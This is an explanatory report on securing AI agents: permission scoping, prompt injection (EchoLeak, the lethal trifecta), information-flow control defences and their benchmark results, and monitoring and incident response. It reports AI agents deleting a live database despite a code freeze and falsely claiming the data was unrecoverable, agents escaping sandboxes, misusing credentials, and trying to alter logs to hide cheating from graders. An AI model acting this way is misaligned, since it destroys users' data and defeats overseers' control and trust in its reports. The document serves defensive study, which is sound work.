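To test the idea, Noyan published a dataset in July 2026 with 600 tasks and 15 permissions. The tasks come from an invented software company with six departments. One run of a language model wrote the requests without access to the list of permissions, and a second run labelled each request with the minimum permissions it needed. At first, 46 requests needed a permission that the department's ceiling did not allow. Most of these were sensible requests that the company's rules had not provided for. Changes to the ceilings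 and the written policy reduced the number to three. Real companies would probably find similar gaps if they compared their access rules with what staff ask for.

A human expert independently labelled 60 of the tasks. Agreement with the model was 0.917, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Where they disagreed, the model had more often withheld a permission the expert thought necessary than granted an extra one. The expert then reviewed the disagreements alongside the model's explanations, and attributed ten to human error, eight to model error and two to ambiguity. Agreement rose to 0.967 after this review, but the earlier figure is fairer because the expert had not yet seen the model's explanations.

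### Errors in both directions

In September, Noyan (2026) tested the classifier itself in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. He trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model that a company can run on its own machines, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies. Before the experiments, he decided that for real use, fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need and precision should be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged over the 15 types.

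| Classifier | Tasks with an unnecessary permission | Tasks missing a necessary permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |

RoBERTa-large, the small model, granted unnecessary permissions less often than Claude Haiku but blocked more work. Noyan tried six settings for how confident each model had to be before it granted a permission, and none met both parts of his standard. The strictest setting raised RoBERTa-large's precision to 0.941 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. The loosest reduced that share to 10% for Claude Haiku, but with a precision of only 0.697.

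Noyan also estimated how much unnecessary exposure the system removes. He weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and compared the result with an agent that holds all 15. Department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The gap suggests that permissions set by task can be much tighter than permissions set by role. But the measure also counts withheld permissions that the system should have granted, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Few companies give every agent every permission, so department ceilings are a more realistic starting point. Compared with that, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining weighted total.

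A single permission, reading a database, made up a quarter of the excess grants, and about a third after weighting by risk. It covers both harmless tables and customers' personal data, so even a perfect classifier could not allow access to one without the other. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier.

The rules against combinations had a similar problem. One forbids an agent from having permission both to read a database and to send outside email, the combination in the renewals example. Four departments needed both for their normal work, so Noyan exempted them. No other department's ceiling contained both permissions, so the rule blocked nothing. When he applied all three rules to the ceilings without the classifier, they reduced the weighted exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate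 tasks. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent would not have used both forbidden permissions. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second permission would avoid blocking most of these tasks, but Noyan has not tested one.

These results come from invented, harmless requests. Noyan ran no live agent, issued no credentials and included no attacks, so the study shows how well software can predict permissions from a description but not how well the system would resist an attacker.

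### Blocked work and approval prompts

At RoBERTa-large's error rate, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would have about 210 with a permission missing. Some would fail. Asking the user for approval could resolve the others, but this protects the company only if the user considers the request.

Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure as a sign that people approve requests so they can get on with their work. The figure doesn't show how many users read the prompts, since most of the requests may well have been harmless. But a dangerous request would arrive among many routine ones, and the agent would have stopped work until the user answered. Goel rates human approval as the strongest protection for sensitive operations, but warns of approval fatigue and long delays.

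Automatically refusing more requests may reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In another of Goel's tests, the agent could run any command, although it only needed to read and write files. It used this unneeded access in four of ten runs. Removing the command tool prevented this, but the number of completed tasks fell from seven to six. With so few runs, that drop could easily be due to chance.

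Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that reserves human attention for unusual requests. An agent starts with very little access and takes out short leases for more, for example up to an hour for reading and 20 minutes for writing. Each lease draws on a budget that refills slowly, and it uses more of the budget when the agent makes many requests or comes close to a forbidden combination. The system notifies the owner only when the budget can't cover a request.

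Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack in which an agent, following a planted instruction, asks to read one private repository after another. It gets access to eight before its budget runs out. The owner then receives the next 22 requests as a single question, which looks much stranger than 22 separate prompts would. The agent can still read the eight repositories for up to 18 minutes, but the rule against combinations keeps it from sending their contents out. The researchers chose the numbers to show how the mechanism works and have not tested it with real agents or users.

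### Deletions at Replit and AWS

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

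Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. By announcing these changes, he largely conceded Lemkin's complaint that the product had given him no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin's instruction had left the agent's access to the live database unchanged.

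A task-based system might not have saved the database. An agent that builds an application has to write to some database, so a classifier might well have granted permission to write. Protecting the live data would have required separate permissions for test data and live data. Noyan's dataset can't show how a classifier would choose between them, because its fictional company never lets agents write to databases.

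The second case happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing unnamed employees, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system, and that the agent had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours, an outage one employee called entirely foreseeable. According to the newspaper, the company treated such agents as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change.

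Amazon publicly disputed this account. It said the interruption affected a single service in one region in China, and that user error, not AI, caused it. According to Amazon, an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

The two versions agree on most of the facts. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage whichever tool the engineer used. Its critics can answer that the engineer's excess permissions did no damage until an agent used them, and that Amazon had chosen to let agents do so. Outsiders cannot know whether an engineer working by hand would also have deleted the environment.

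Afterwards, Amazon required a second person's review for access to live systems. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. A colleague's review also has an advantage over an approval prompt, because the colleague isn't waiting for the agent to finish.

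## Data access and the paths by which data leaves

An employee who connects an assistant to her work account usually lets it read her mail, search the company's documents and send messages. These permissions don't settle which documents the assistant should read, whether their text is trustworthy, or where the assistant may send what it has read. A file server checks only whether an account may open a file. It can't verify that the contents are true or control a copy once the assistant has one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even a sandboxed assistant can leak confidential data in a plausible message if the sandbox permits outgoing email.

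### Old files, saved notes and logs

Many organisations have files that far more people can open than anyone intended. Suppose a manager shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company because one colleague couldn't open it. This does no harm for years because nobody else knows the folder is there. Then the company introduces an assistant that answers questions from its documents. For each question, search software finds related passages and adds them to the model's input. An employee asks how large pay rises usually are, and the answer quotes her colleagues' reviews.

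Every permission check in this example worked as designed, because the employee had permission to open the folder. An on-behalf-of token would therefore have made no difference. Leaving sensitive folders out of the search index is quicker than correcting years of careless sharing, but then the assistant can't search those folders for the staff who need them.

Many agents also keep notes between sessions. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the runtime looks up relevant memories whenever a message or scheduled task arrives, and puts them into the prompt along with the chat history and the user's preferences. A note about a customer's illness, saved on Monday, can be added to the prompt on Thursday for a task that involves writing to someone else. A false or malicious note can last just as long, and deleting the email it came from doesn't delete the note.

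Passwords and keys spread in a similar way. Removing them from the settings of the agent's machine helps, but they also appear in the output of other programs. In Goel's example, a release pipeline fails and writes an error message containing keys, which the agent can then read. The keys may then end up in the agent's transcript, and Pirch and colleagues point out that transcripts can hold sensitive data the user never sees on screen.

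Investigators need records of what an agent read, but a company that logs everything an agent reads creates a second copy of its most sensitive data. People who can open the log may not be authorized to open the original files. Software can strip secrets from logs before storing them. Goel considers this easy to add but not a fix for the underlying problem, since it misses some secrets and removes some harmless text. Recording only which file the agent opened would be safer, but if the file later changed, investigators might be unable to reconstruct what the agent had read.

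### Instructions and data in one stream

Trust is harder to check than access because a language model receives all its text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The operator's rules, the user's request and the email the agent has just opened all go into that sequence. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models can't reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source.

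Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but current language models offer no equally firm separation. A developer can put markers around outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, but the markers and the warning are also only text. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way.

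Training a model never to follow instructions it finds in documents would not help, because some of the tasks people give agents consist of following such instructions. For example, people ask agents to work through a to-do list in an email or to set up a program from its manual.

Newer models are better at resisting planted instructions. The GPT-5.1 agent in Goel's experiment followed them in nine of ten runs, while two models from 2026 resisted all 20 attempts in a simulated bank that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes. But these were fixed attacks, and a real attacker can try again with different wording. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested both fixed and adapted attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent frontier model. Without any defence, fewer than 10% of fixed attacks succeeded. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks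 adapted to the target still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. In the banking tests, adapted attacks on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left most of the decision to the agent, and in 13.9% when the request was fully specified. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

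### An email assistant with one part removed

Willison doubts that anyone can reliably block planted instructions, so he looks at what they could achieve if they worked. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and it is another case of permissions that are safe separately but not together. An email assistant usually has all three. The mailbox alone supplies the first two, because it holds private correspondence and anyone who knows the address can add text to it.

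Without access to private data, the assistant could still use the company's published price list to answer enquiries sent to a public address. It could no longer find last month's contract or remind its user what she had promised a client. It would also have to answer each enquiry without access to earlier ones, because customers put private details in their messages too. A planted instruction could still make the assistant send a false reply, but it would have nothing confidential to reveal.

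To remove untrusted content, the company would have to hide all outside mail from the assistant. The assistant could then summarise internal discussions and prepare meetings, but it would be of little use for dealing with customers and suppliers. Some risk would remain, because colleagues forward outside messages and paste in text from websites.

If a company removes the assistant's ability to send data out, the assistant can still read most of what it could before. It can sort, summarise and draft messages, but the user has to send each one herself, so the assistant can't chase late invoices overnight. Disabling the send function isn't enough. Willison notes that data can also leave when software loads an image from the web or when the user clicks a link the assistant has written. The company would have to block these routes too, and some answers would lose useful links and pictures.

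For most people, the last option, closing the route by which data leaves, is probably the least disruptive. Vendors seem to agree, since Willison reports that they usually responded to such flaws this way. But it doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, because a planted instruction could still lead the assistant to delete mail or mislead its user.

A company can also limit where data can be sent by allowing only approved recipients. *aiAuthZ* tested such a list for payments. The list blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The test was very small, and the attack had failed against both models even without the list, so the list's only effect in this test was to block legitimate work.

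### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three parts of Willison's condition. Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, could read the mail and files its user could read. It also drew on messages from outside senders, and the software that displayed its answers could contact outside servers. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could obtain internal data by sending one email. The recipient didn't have to click on anything; Copilot only had to retrieve the email while answering one of her later questions.

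Microsoft had a classifier that looked for planted instructions in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a restriction that let the interface load content only from approved sites. The researchers found a way past all three. Narrower permissions for Copilot would have limited what it could reveal, but the user herself was authorized to read the files.

Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June, saying that customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks. Microsoft's record of the flaw, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. That score reflects what an attacker could have done, and nobody is known to have lost data.

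EchoLeak stood out because it required no click and affected a product that thousands of businesses had connected to their internal files. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production, and say that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. This seems overstated, since Willison lists more than a dozen earlier reports of similar flaws, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023.

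Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. This removes the untrusted content, but its answers may then leave out something relevant. In May 2026 Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a notice of another flaw in Copilot that may have had a different cause.

### Labels that travel with the data

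Information-flow control labels each piece of data with how trustworthy it is and who may read it. A fixed program outside the model checks these labels before any action, so the method doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. Dorothy Denning set out the underlying theory in 1976.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how this works for agents. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds counts as untrusted. Another label lists the permitted readers. When an agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result:

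readers(summary) = readers(budget) ∩ readers(schedule)

If Anna, Ben and Carla may read the budget, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the schedule, then only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both.

The checking program then applies two main rules. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the agent's decision to take it. It allows a message if the message passes the same test or if every recipient already has permission to read the contents. The agent can therefore send a confidential file to an outside lawyer at its user's request if it has read nothing untrusted. Once it has read a stranger's email, it can send the file only to people on the file's list of permitted readers. Such a check would have stopped EchoLeak only if it had also covered the requests that Copilot's interface made while displaying an answer.

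An email assistant reads messages from strangers, so under these rules it would soon be able to do very little. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids much of this problem by using two models. Suppose a user writes, "Send Ben the budget, at the new address in his last email." The planning model sees this request but not the email, and writes a short program to carry it out. When the program reaches the email, it passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.

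An instruction hidden in Ben's email therefore can't add a step to the program. It can still change the address, so CaMeL also needs the labels. Before the budget is sent, the checking program finds that the address came from an email and that the address's owner may not be on the budget's list of readers. It then blocks the action, though a system of this kind can ask the user instead.

### Attacks stopped and work lost

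Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tasks in banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel. It plants malicious instructions in the data and measures how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's results for two models, in which 1 of 1,926 attacks succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks depending on the area. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three areas but only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

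Odersky and colleagues built a successor, TACIT, whose agent writes programs in the language Scala. A compiler rejects any program that could send protected data somewhere it doesn't belong, and the agent's model never sees that data. If the agent requests a summary of a confidential contract, a separate trusted model writes it, the user reads it and the agent receives only a placeholder. On AgentDojo, TACIT also let through 1 of 1,926 attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed far more travel tasks than CaMeL, but with o4-mini-high it completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in every area.

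The most promising successor is probably RANDORI, which Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its label checks off and on. Some of these runs did not finish, so the number of attacks varies.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
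| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI, checks always on | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI, checks always on | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

RANDORI achieves this result partly because the agent first runs its program on invented data and corrects its mistakes there, before any untrusted text can influence it. The program can also declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data, which the researchers call endorsement. Without endorsement, completion with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2%, because some tasks require the agent to act on what a file contains. Garby and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that their system tracks labels correctly. They also found places where CaMeL, which has no such proof, loses track of a label.

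The banking suite has only 16 user tasks, so its margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more. This may explain why CaMeL completed 62.5% of banking tasks in its published results with o4-mini-high but only 37.5% in the rerun. Other systems have shown similar losses, though. *SPA* (2026) reports that label checks reduced completed tasks from 53% to 29%, mostly because the checks stopped the agent from using untrusted results in a sensitive action.

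The checks also had few attacks left to stop. In *SPA*, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without them, and CaMeL's figures are similar. An agent that plans before it reads anything untrusted resists most of AgentDojo's attacks, since the plan often lacks the tool the attacker needs. Garby and colleagues estimate that this alone defeats about two-thirds of the banking attacks. The labels are still needed, because an attacker who knew the system would concentrate on the remaining third.

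Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think such comparisons exaggerate how much the checks limit agents. Earlier studies counted a task as lost if a check blocked any step, and compared the results with unprotected agents that acted freely. But many companies would make a person approve each consequential action. With labels, the agent needs to ask only when an action fails the check. The researchers' agent, PRUDENTIA, plans its work to avoid such failures and can ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten steps. On AgentDojo, this reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The calculation assumes that users would approve the requests on tasks that the agent completed, so it doesn't measure how carefully they would read them.

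Labels also tend to spread. An agent that has read one confidential record may have to treat everything it writes afterwards as confidential, and any agent that receives its messages inherits the label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this using random tasks of up to 20 steps, without a language model. Sending all messages through a central coordinator spread the labels further than letting agents message each other directly, by about five percentage points of all steps in one comparison. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it entirely, so a useful system also needs a way to remove labels.

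Automatically removing labels brings back some uncertainty. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an agent's action and drops the labels from the others. With a small model, this eliminated half of the needless labels but produced misses in 3.9% of test episodes. A company would have to decide whether the extra completed work is worth those misses.

### What labels let through

Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, but the agent had endorsed the file in advance, so the check allowed the payment. Without endorsement, the check blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked payment of a genuine bill. Labels record where a payment request came from, but they can't show whether the user owes the money.

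Trusted data can also be wrong. If a clerk mistypes a supplier's account number in the company's own records, the number is still labeled trusted and the agent pays a stranger. An agent can also make a mistake without reading anything untrusted. Accounts of the PocketOS deletion don't mention planted text, so a check for untrusted data would probably have let that request through.

The labels also don't stop an agent from sending a permitted recipient more than the company intended. An outside accountant may be allowed to read every invoice a company sends, but the company may want him to see only the one he asked about. If the agent attaches all of them, each passes the check. The labels also don't control what he does with the copies.

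The list of permitted readers usually comes from a document's sharing settings, so any mistakes in those settings carry over to the list. If salary reviews are mistakenly shared with the whole company, the check will let the assistant send them to any employee.

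## Monitoring, alerts and response

Permissions and data labels block only requests that break a rule. To limit the harm from requests that the system accepts, the operator has to record what its agents do, detect harmful activity in the records, decide how to respond, and stop the agent before it does more harm.

If any step fails, the others are not enough. Anthropic had recorded its models' break-ins but took up to three months to look for them. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 27 June but let the run continue. In September, according to California's complaint, it detected an escape quickly but took two more hours to stop the run. Recording can also fail, and an action that leaves no trace can't trigger an alert.

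Four fairly reliable steps can still make an unreliable system. If each works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, all four work in only about 66% of cases. Raising detection alone to 99% improves this to about 72%.

### What a log must hold

An investigator who finds a strange query from the agent that fixed the online shop's sales tax needs to trace it from the database log to the bug report and to a person who can explain it. That is possible only if the entries in the different systems have something in common.

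| What the log should hold | In the sales tax example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The number of the bug report, attached to every request | Shows why the agent was in the database at all |
| Identity | This particular session, the model version and the credential it used | Separates this agent's actions from those of other agents and people |
| Responsible person | The engineer who assigned the bug and the colleague who approved the change | Gives responders somebody to call |
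| Action and result | The query, the database it went to and the number of rows returned | Shows what harm the agent could have done |
| Time | One clock for all systems | Puts events in order |

Organizations can easily forget to name the person responsible for an agent. An agent that starts on a schedule has no user, so the organization has to name an owner beforehand.

Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared an Artifactory credential, so a log entry under it couldn't by itself show which agent had made it. This matters most when agents work together, because one agent's note or download may look harmless until someone sees what the others did with it. After the July attack, security advisers in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommended collecting logs in one place and comparing activity across agent runs.

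OpenAI has since built part of this link. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which the company announced on 9 November. Every research job that runs agents must belong to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to do. Control Room gives each job its own ID, which the job must include in every request for model output, so all model output is tied to a job. To tie a database query to the job as well, the database would have to record the same ID.

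The log also has to be outside the agent's permissions. An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence of a mistake, perhaps only because it was told to free up disk space. OpenAI found that the models behind the July attack sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. The separation between agents and monitoring was weaker on 19 July, when agents read credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

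Logs are safest when the runtime, or the service that receives the request, writes each entry and sends it to a store owned by a different account. The store should accept new entries from the runtime but no changes or deletions. The agent can still add misleading text to its transcript, but it can't remove the record of what it did.

### A thousand false alarms a day

A complete log of a large company's agents is far too long for people to read, so software has to pick out the suspicious parts. Take a company with 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of which are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

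true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 106 is real. Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1, so even the monitor's tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. The monitor also misses a harmful session about every two days.

If each alarm took a person ten minutes, the day's alarms would take 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. They would see about 105 false alarms for every real one, and would probably become as careless as users who approve one permission prompt after another.

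Stopping every flagged session automatically would interrupt 1,000 harmless sessions, or 0.1% of the company's work. Many companies could accept that if someone could lift each pause within minutes, but hardly if each false alarm ended a training run that had taken weeks or closed an account that hundreds of people shared. A monitor this accurate is therefore good enough to trigger a brief, reversible pause, but not anything drastic.

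A second monitor can make human review manageable. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 9 true and 10 false alarms remain, and one person can read them in a little over three hours. This works only if the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. Two monitors built on the same model may well miss the same things.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. After automated filtering and summarising, people review about 50 of them. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the records of internal coding agents went on to further review.

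Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, present these figures as a sign that developers are handing the review of AI over to AI. But the low share of human review is weak evidence of a problem. In the example above, a team that read every alarm would still look at only 0.1% of sessions. A more important number is how many real cases were among the 99,950 or so weekly flags that nobody at Anthropic read, which can't be worked out from the number of reviews.

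A company can estimate such losses by checking a random sample of what its filters discard. OpenAI does something similar, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. It passes a random 5% of the activity that its first filter classifies as harmless to the next layer of monitoring. Another model reviews the activity at that layer, so this doesn't reveal what both would miss.

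### Eighty actions in half an hour

The attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of what a delay costs. Its agents took about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days, which is 216 half-hours:

17,600 / 216 ≈ 81

A delay of 30 minutes therefore allows about 80 actions. This is only an average, and the busiest half-hours must have been much worse.

Since August, OpenAI has aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. At the July rate, agents could take about 160 actions in that hour. Almost all of the delay comes from detecting and deciding, since Control Room's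 final cut-off takes at most 35 seconds, or fewer than two actions.

A response within an hour is fast enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days. On 19 July, OpenAI's alert came two hours and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. A rule requiring the team to pause within half an hour unless it had ruled out a real problem might have prevented that, provided the team paused the right run. But no reviewer can respond in time to an action that does all its damage at once, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Such actions need a check beforehand or a delay like the one Railway has since added.

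A company can base its response to an alarm on how clearly the alarm indicates a violation, because some alarms are false and agents act too quickly to always wait for a person. If a sandbox should have no internet access, any successful connection to an outside address is a clear violation with few innocent explanations, so software can pause the run immediately and let a person decide whether to resume it. The same applies to the use of a decoy credential that nobody has any reason to use, and OpenAI included such tripwires in its August plans. An odd passage in an agent's reasoning is more ambiguous and should go to a reviewer first.

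Pausing by default also means that work stays paused if nobody responds. OpenAI's rule still relies on the people who receive the alert to act, but the company was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if they don't answer. Developers are under pressure to pause less, however, because each additional human check adds delay. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that its Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

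### A hazard analysis of coding agents

Deadlines help only if somebody has the authority to act on them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) examined how AI developers divide up such responsibilities by studying coding agents inside a frontier developer. Carlucci works at the University of Oxford, one co-author works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and the other two are independent researchers. The paper defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

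Many older methods of safety analysis trace an accident back to a part that broke. The researchers wanted to find dangers that can arise while every part works, so they chose three methods that look at how parts interact:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines a written plan. For each control, it asks who is in charge, what that person may do and what information comes back.
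- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for ways in which a command could be unsafe, for example because it is missing, wrong or too late.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) asks how small, ordinary variations in daily work could add up to a dangerous result.

The researchers had no access to a real developer, so they built a generic one from public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on individual models, and legislation in California and the EU. They assumed it has reasonable safeguards, such as layered monitoring, sandboxes and human review of code. An appendix lists the sources for each assumption, including OpenAI's acknowledgement that its internal coding agents can inspect the code of their own safeguards and might try to change it.

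The first main finding is that review comes late. Anthropic and OpenAI both described monitoring that examined coding sessions after they had ended. OpenAI's covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes. By then, a colleague may already have approved the agent's code and added it to the shared codebase without seeing the monitor's warning. STPA also showed that even if the monitor worked, an order to stop an agent could come too late because the signal sat in a queue or the decision took too long.

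Carlucci and colleagues also found that the companies' public documents don't identify who keeps the access rules up to date, who assesses catastrophic risk, who can pause or restrict a model, or who reports incidents. The documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before its audit is complete, but no role that can withdraw the model afterwards. The researchers note that the companies may have assigned these duties without saying so publicly.

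The third finding is that rules can weaken over time without anyone intending it. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and rarely take them back. They switch off alerts that have never caught anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while agents write more code. Each decision makes sense on its own, but they all result from the same pressure to work faster, so several safeguards weaken together. In the false-alarm calculation, where only 10 sessions in a million are harmful, an alert for one rare kind of harm may produce nothing but false alarms for months, and staff could easily decide to switch it off.

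A new model can create such a gap immediately if the monitors are still tuned to the previous one. Human review can also become less independent. An agent usually submits an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may only check that the code does what the agent claims. Over months, people also come to judge new code partly by the tests and documentation that agents wrote.

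The evidence for these findings varies in strength. The finding that review happens late rests on the companies' own descriptions. The finding about missing owners is well supported for public documents, but it only hints at what happens inside the companies. The weakening of rules is a plausible hypothesis, because FRAM is meant for observing people at work and the researchers could only read about that work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to get around the controls, but OpenAI's agents were trying to do so in July. The researchers used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, discarded two that didn't hold up, and gave no estimates of likelihood.

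A developer could check the hypothesis with its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. If these figures rose steadily while the written rules stayed the same, the safeguards would be weakening.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report on the July attack, published two months after this paper, describes a real case of late decisions and unclear responsibility. An early alert on 27 June was for agents scanning the internal network. OpenAI says the responders who investigated saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But the run continued, and the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board.

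Agents had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts before the July attack. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used an exposed credential to search the platform for a file. On 26 May, other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI reconstructed these events afterwards and has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the attack. Even so, a monitor that detected the use of outside credentials could have raised an alarm about two months earlier.

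An alarm about scanning may have looked normal in a test of break-ins, which would help explain the decision to let the run continue. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can take several specialist teams. IANS therefore advises companies to define in advance when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident and what staff must then do. For a test like ExploitGym, an incident could simply be any activity outside the machines assigned to the test.

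The decision to resume evaluations on 7 July, after agents had taken over Artifactory, is harder to defend. Despite OpenAI's repairs, the agents still tended to behave the same way and could still use Artifactory. Jake Williams, an adviser quoted by IANS, calls the failure to add monitoring at that point "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI may have had reasons it hasn't published. But watching Artifactory closely for new messages and outside connections would have been a small effort compared with what followed.

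OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour, though the evidence varies between safeguards. Its filters for dangerous cyber requests would have flagged the ExploitGym outputs as unsafe, but they would also have flagged the permitted parts of the test, so they couldn't have singled out the escape. A more useful safeguard is auto-review, in which a second model checks requests that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested. Models also attacked systems outside the test less than one hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in OpenAI's products.

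When testing what a model can do, there is good reason to remove anything that blocks or discourages it, but not monitors that only watch and alert staff, because these don't affect the results. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running during the July evaluations. In August it explained that it had concentrated them on internal deployment and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest uses, and hadn't applied them to every run with tools.

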